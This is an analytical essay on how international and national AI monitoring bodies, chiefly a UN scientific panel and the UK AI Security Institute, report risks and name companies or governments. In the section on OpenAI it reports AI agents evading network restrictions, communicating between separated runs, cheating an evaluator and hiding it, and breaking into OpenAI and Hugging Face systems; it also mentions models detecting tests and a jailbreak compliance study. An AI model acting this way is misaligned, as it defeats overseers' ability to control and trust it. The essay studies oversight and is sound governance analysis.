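The panel made an exception for Mythos, an Anthropic model, which it named in a box on cyberattacks. It reported that such models had found flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. On a test of reproducing known flaws, the 2026 models succeeded 83.1 percent of the time, up from 66.6 percent for the previous generation. Anthropic had announced much of this in April, and a company has little reason to object when a UN panel repeats evidence of its model's capabilities.

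The panel did not criticise any government by name. It cited a study of 37 countries that found language models were more favourable towards those with tighter media control, but it did not name any of them.

The July report is uneven in how it covers the likelihood and size of AI's effects. For economic growth, the panel gave a range of forecasts and the median from a large survey of economists, who expected AI to be adding about 1.2 percent a year to American productivity by 2030. For the worst dangers, it wrote only that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent. Such answers are rough guesses and vary a lot with the wording of the question, but long-range productivity forecasts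 are also unreliable, and the panel could have printed both with the same caveats.

The executive summary doesn't name any AI developers, so anything the panel wrote about particular companies elsewhere fails the headline test. The co-chairs spoke more sharply than the report, though they didn't name anyone either. In a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science could not guarantee AI would not cause catastrophic harm. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, called the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too high. At the IMF before 2008, by contrast, the leaders were more optimistic than their staff.

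Every government got the report at the same time, so it easily passes the test of telling the other members. It also passes the test of evenhandedness, because it criticises nobody. The lack of criticism may be one reason the report was well received in China. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praised its "unity and cohesion". Its summary gave the American shares of computing power and models but left out the Chinese ones.

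The International AI Safety Report has much the same strengths and weaknesses. In its February 2026 summary, the report noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That finding is serious and fairly precise, but the report didn't name the companies there, though Anthropic and OpenAI had each announced this about their own products.

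### OpenAI by name

By September the UN panel was much blunter. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's summary of its first thematic brief, describes what AI agents did between May and July 2026 while OpenAI was training and testing them on cybersecurity. The agents got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the summary, nobody directed the individual steps.

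The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI named both companies in the brief's title and published it on 21 September, as world leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly. The panel wrote in the press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" and that current training methods can lead agents to "knowingly violate safety instructions". It produced the brief in about two months. The IMF's evaluators, who had far more to examine, published their findings almost two and a half years after Lehman Brothers failed.

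The brief meets the tests for naming, prominence and telling everyone, but not the one for likelihood, because the panel declined to estimate how probable a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The panel also made no recommendations, as its mandate requires.

How severely the panel judged OpenAI is open to dispute. It wrote that the immediate lesson was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", but did not say who had overlooked them. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, complain that the panel treated a company's failure as a failure of its model. They quote a passage that says "agent activity" caused a piece of software to fail, without mentioning who built the agents or gave them a network to attack. They would have preferred a brief about legal liability.

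Tucker and colleagues have a point about the wording, which matters for candour because a reader who blames the agents will not ask what OpenAI's managers knew. But they also quote the panel's statement that the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", which is a mild judgement on the company. And if training does produce agents that hide what they are doing, nobody would learn how to stop it just by suing the company. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a similar complaint about the July report, though he approves of a line in it that blames most harm on decisions about design and deployment.

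The panel was limited in what it could say because its evidence came from disclosures by the two companies and an investigation by the non-profit METR. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that OpenAI itself engaged METR for a short review that would answer a specific set of questions. METR openly said that this was not a full investigation of the causes. A panel that relies on such material can't know what was left out, even if it is frank about what the material contains.

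### Mandate or reluctance

The panel's mandate doesn't explain why the panel left the chatbot company unnamed in July, since the panel put OpenAI in a title under the same mandate less than three months later. The omission could still be innocent. The members had only three months to write the July report, and some may have wanted to be careful about cases still in court.

Both documents fit a pattern in which the panel names a company when the fact is neutral or flattering, or when the company has already admitted it. OpenAI had disclosed the breach, whereas makers of companion chatbots are fighting lawsuits. This is a sensible way to avoid errors, and perhaps nobody chose it deliberately. But a monitor that does this can only repeat warnings that the company has accepted. We will learn more when the panel has good evidence against a company that denies it, and more still if the panel treats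 American and Chinese denials the same way.

The mandate does prevent the panel from saying some things. The panel can't discuss a model that a government reserves for its own military hackers, however dangerous that model is to hospitals abroad. It also can't ask the United States or China to change a law.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that "some legally mandated disclosures" exist but did not say which governments require few of them. The revoked American reporting order and the Chinese exemption for unreleased systems are both public knowledge, and both affect how much anyone knows about the most capable models. The panel could have described these gaps in the law without prescribing a remedy, so reluctance or haste seems a more likely explanation for the omission than its mandate.

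### Criticising a company and criticising its government

National institutes have been more specific than any international body. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without help in every run that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. The institute also said the task was easier because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

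This is close to what a candid finding should look like. The title names the models, and the result comes with a success rate, a cost and caveats. A bank would still have to work out its own risk, because a success rate in a test isn't the probability of an attack. The warning came too late to hold back GPT-6.2 Astra, which was already on sale, but early enough for companies to improve their defences.

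The finding was also fairly comfortable to publish, because the institute concluded that it supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. This case doesn't show what the institute would do if it thought a company was wrong. The institute does write about more than one company, and that month it also reported how often an Anthropic model had suspected that it was in a test.

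The institute understandably did not say whether the American government should have let OpenAI sell these models. Its tests show what a model can do, but to criticise a government it would need to know what officials had been told, what powers they had and why they didn't use them. Its testers don't collect this evidence. The institute also needs companies' cooperation, which OpenAI can give without asking the American government. And because the institute is part of the British government, any verdict it gave on American law would be one government's verdict on another. An international panel doesn't belong to a single government, so its silence about governments is harder to excuse.

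Naming only the company can point readers to the wrong remedy. Suppose a dangerous model reaches the market because the host government has no legal power to stop it. The company can fix that model, but other companies could still release dangerous ones, so the monitoring body also needs to report that the government lacks this power.

People often hear criticism of a company as criticism of its country. *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), a report on the UN panel's brief by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, introduced Hugging Face as a US company and OpenAI as "another U.S. AI company". Those descriptions are accurate and ordinary in a news story, but the panel's press release hadn't mentioned either company's nationality.

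The American member of the institutes' network went much further in September 2025, when it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, while American models complied with 8 percent. The US Commerce Secretary used the announcement to celebrate American dominance and call reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The numbers may well be right, but a Chinese reader has good reason to wonder whether the institute would have published them if the results had been reversed.

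An international monitor could report separately on what the AI system did and on what the host government knew and was able to do about it. If it did this for every serious case, officials in Washington and Beijing would find it harder to claim that it had singled them out.

### What governments and companies have proposed

On the day the UN panel published a brief with OpenAI's name in the title, a group of national leaders called for control of frontier AI. In the text posted by the President of the Republic of Finland, they wrote that AI systems had recently been getting around testing safeguards and "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The brief covered the same kind of event, but the leaders, who have to deal with Washington, didn't name OpenAI.

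The leaders asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that would set standards and "enable verification". Enabling verification is weaker than carrying it out, and the call doesn't specify who would write the institution's findings or who could publish them. The leaders' demands of companies and governments are more useful to a monitor. They want mandatory pre-release testing by evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reporting of serious incidents.

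President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI the next day, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The day after that, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. It isn't obvious how much this request matters, since companies could disclose incidents without the Security Council. Still, a government is in a weaker position to refuse oversight on its companies' behalf when those companies are asking for some.

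Ten companies have since promised outside testing in the Paris Call, as Stanciuc reported. How much that promise helps a monitor depends on whether the testers can publish results the company dislikes. If they can't, the monitor will hear mainly about tests that went well.

Industry leaders have suggested much stronger bodies. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an authority modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. It would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict the release of models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has argued for combining a joint research centre like CERN (the European physics laboratory), an inspectorate like the IAEA, and a body something like the UN in which many countries would decide how to use the technology. These proposals mainly concern powers of inspection and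 leave open what an inspector could publish about the United States. The IAEA's own strongest powers apply to countries without nuclear weapons.

In aviation and finance, international bodies review governments rather than companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and airports. It asks every country the same questions and publishes scores. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, sends experts from several countries to review each member and publishes their reports.

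The Task Force's record is mixed. In 2016 its reviewers candidly gave the United States the lowest possible grade on a rule about finding out who really owns a company. But the Task Force's public list of countries with serious deficiencies has included Iceland and Turkey and never the United States. Countries are listed when they accumulate bad grades, and the United States had done well on most other rules, so this isn't proof of favouritism. The absence does suggest that a powerful member can accept a frank report more easily than a place on the list.

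Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international AI organisation should certify countries in roughly this way, and that members should restrict trade with countries that fail. The threat of trade restrictions would give the organisation's findings a great deal of influence, but it would also make them harder to write. A reviewer grading the United States would know that a failing grade meant asking dozens of governments to start a trade dispute with it. It may be wiser to keep the findings separate from any penalty and let governments decide later how to respond.

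In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. China has presented it mainly as a way to share AI with developing countries and bring national rules closer together. Both aims are worthwhile, and neither requires members to review one another. If the organisation took up monitoring, it would struggle to convince outsiders that it judged Chinese companies as strictly as American ones.

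The *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, by academics at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, pays more attention to publication than any other proposal. Its experts would have no direct ties to industry or government, though each working group could include up to three people with industry ties. A working group would publish its report as a preliminary draft as soon as the group itself had approved it, so the draft would already be public by the time a government complained. But the draft would contain more mistakes, and corrections rarely get as much attention as the first version.

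### The bodies compared

The ratings in the table are judgements of how likely each body is to get a warning about a leading AI power through each of the five required steps.

| Body | Set-up | Evidence | Analysis | Writing | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN AI panel | Fair: wide membership, but no military AI | Weak: published research and company disclosures | Fair: varied experts who share some sources with the Safety Report | Fair: no government instructions, but needs broad consensus | Strong: no government approval |
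| International AI Safety Report | Fair: no treaty, but no member with a veto | Weak: published research | Fair: over 100 experts, with company reviewers | Fair: writers decide, but leave names out of key findings | Strong: writers have the final say |
| Network of institutes | Fair: includes the United States but not China | Strong: some members test unreleased models | Fair: joint work on methods | Weak: no joint verdicts on companies | Weak: each government decides for itself |
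| UK AI Security Institute | Fair: answers to one government | Strong, while companies cooperate | Strong: has its own testers | Fair: names models but not governments | Fair: publishes often, but is part of a government |
| Leaders' proposed institution | Unclear: a call to "explore" | Promising: seeks access for evaluators | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Agency like the IAEA | Weak: the leading powers must agree to inspection | Strong if they do | Strong: has its own inspectors | Fair: permanent staff | Fair: governments on its board decide what to refer |
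| Review like aviation's or finance's | Fair: covers every member | Fair: governments supply much of it | Fair: same questions for all | Fair: outsiders write it | Fair: published, but governments may have to adopt it |
| China's proposed organisation | Weak: led by a leading AI power | No monitoring role announced | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The bodies that can publish most freely know the least, and governments or companies closely watch the ones that know the most. This is probably because a company shows its unreleased model to people it trusts, or whom its government tells it to trust, and has no such reason to show it to 40 scientists who can publish whatever they like. Any proposal that promises both full access and full freedom to publish should explain why the companies and their governments would accept it.

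### One warning in two designs

Imagine that a company in a leading AI power has built a model that can break into the software banks use to settle payments with each other. Only the company's staff use this model, but an older, weaker version is on sale.

A summarising panel, built like the UN's, considers the question first. The host government says that the internal model is part of a defence project, so the panel is not allowed to discuss it and can consider only the version on sale. The members find one academic paper about that version and a safety document in which the company mentions "strong performance" on security tasks. Eleven members think the danger to payments is real, but others don't want to say so on the basis of one paper. To reach a broad consensus, they write that frontier models may pose growing risks to financial infrastructure. Every government receives this sentence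 on the same morning, and no official has edited it, but it gives a central bank nothing to act on.

Now suppose a testing office does the same job. Its founders let it examine any model that could harm civilians in other countries, regardless of who uses the model. The host government never joined. The office's staff pay for access to the version on sale, and two central banks help them build a copy of a payment network. The model takes over the copy in 4 of 20 runs. An engineer who used to work at a bank points out that a real network would have fraud checks. The team adds them, and the model still succeeds in 3 of 20 runs. The company refuses to let anyone test the internal model, and the report includes the refusal. Nine staff members approve and sign the report. Member governments get it that day, and the public gets it a month later. The central banks start fixing their software.

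The testing office faces retaliation for this, while the summarising panel keeps excellent relations with everybody. The company closes the office's accounts, and the host government calls the office a tool of foreign rivals. The following year, its staff have to test through a member's national institute, with less access than before.

A design can fail even if none of its steps is terrible. If a warning has an independent 80 percent chance of getting through each of the five steps, it has only about a 33 percent chance of getting through all of them. Making one step perfect and leaving the rest alone raises that chance to only about 41 percent. A body could therefore win complete freedom to publish and still lose most of its important warnings at earlier steps.

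The average can also hide a difference between warnings about weak members and warnings about powerful ones. Suppose half the warnings concern weak members and pass each step 95 percent of the time, while the rest concern powerful members and pass 65 percent of the time. The average per step is still 80 percent, but about 77 percent of the warnings about weak members survive all five steps, compared with about 12 percent of those about powerful members. An evaluator who checked each step separately, without asking which members the lost warnings concerned, would conclude that the organisation was fairly healthy.

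The steps aren't really independent, and this can help a reformer. When an analyst expects managers or governments to bury a passage, she has little reason to take the risk of writing it, or to spend three weeks on the test that would support it. If she knows that the passage will come out, that reason for silence goes away. Her manager's incentives change too, because he can no longer delete the finding and would do better to check that it is right. Suppose guaranteed publication also raises the chance of surviving the writing step to 0.95 and the analysis step to 0.85. The total becomes

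0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.95 × 1 ≈ 0.52.

That is a much bigger gain than the 0.41 from fixing publication alone.

Guaranteed publication can also do harm, because companies and governments may hand over less evidence if they know they can't stop a finding. If the chance of getting the evidence fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the total would drop back to about 0.39. That chance would have to fall to about 0.51 before the body did worse than the original 0.33. These figures are invented. A monitor that relied entirely on companies' goodwill might well lose that much, while one that could buy access to released models, build its own tests and publish refusals would lose less.

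For that reason, the order of reforms matters. Founders can write a publication rule into the charter before anyone knows whose company the first critical finding will be about, but the monitor will have to negotiate access again with each new company and model.
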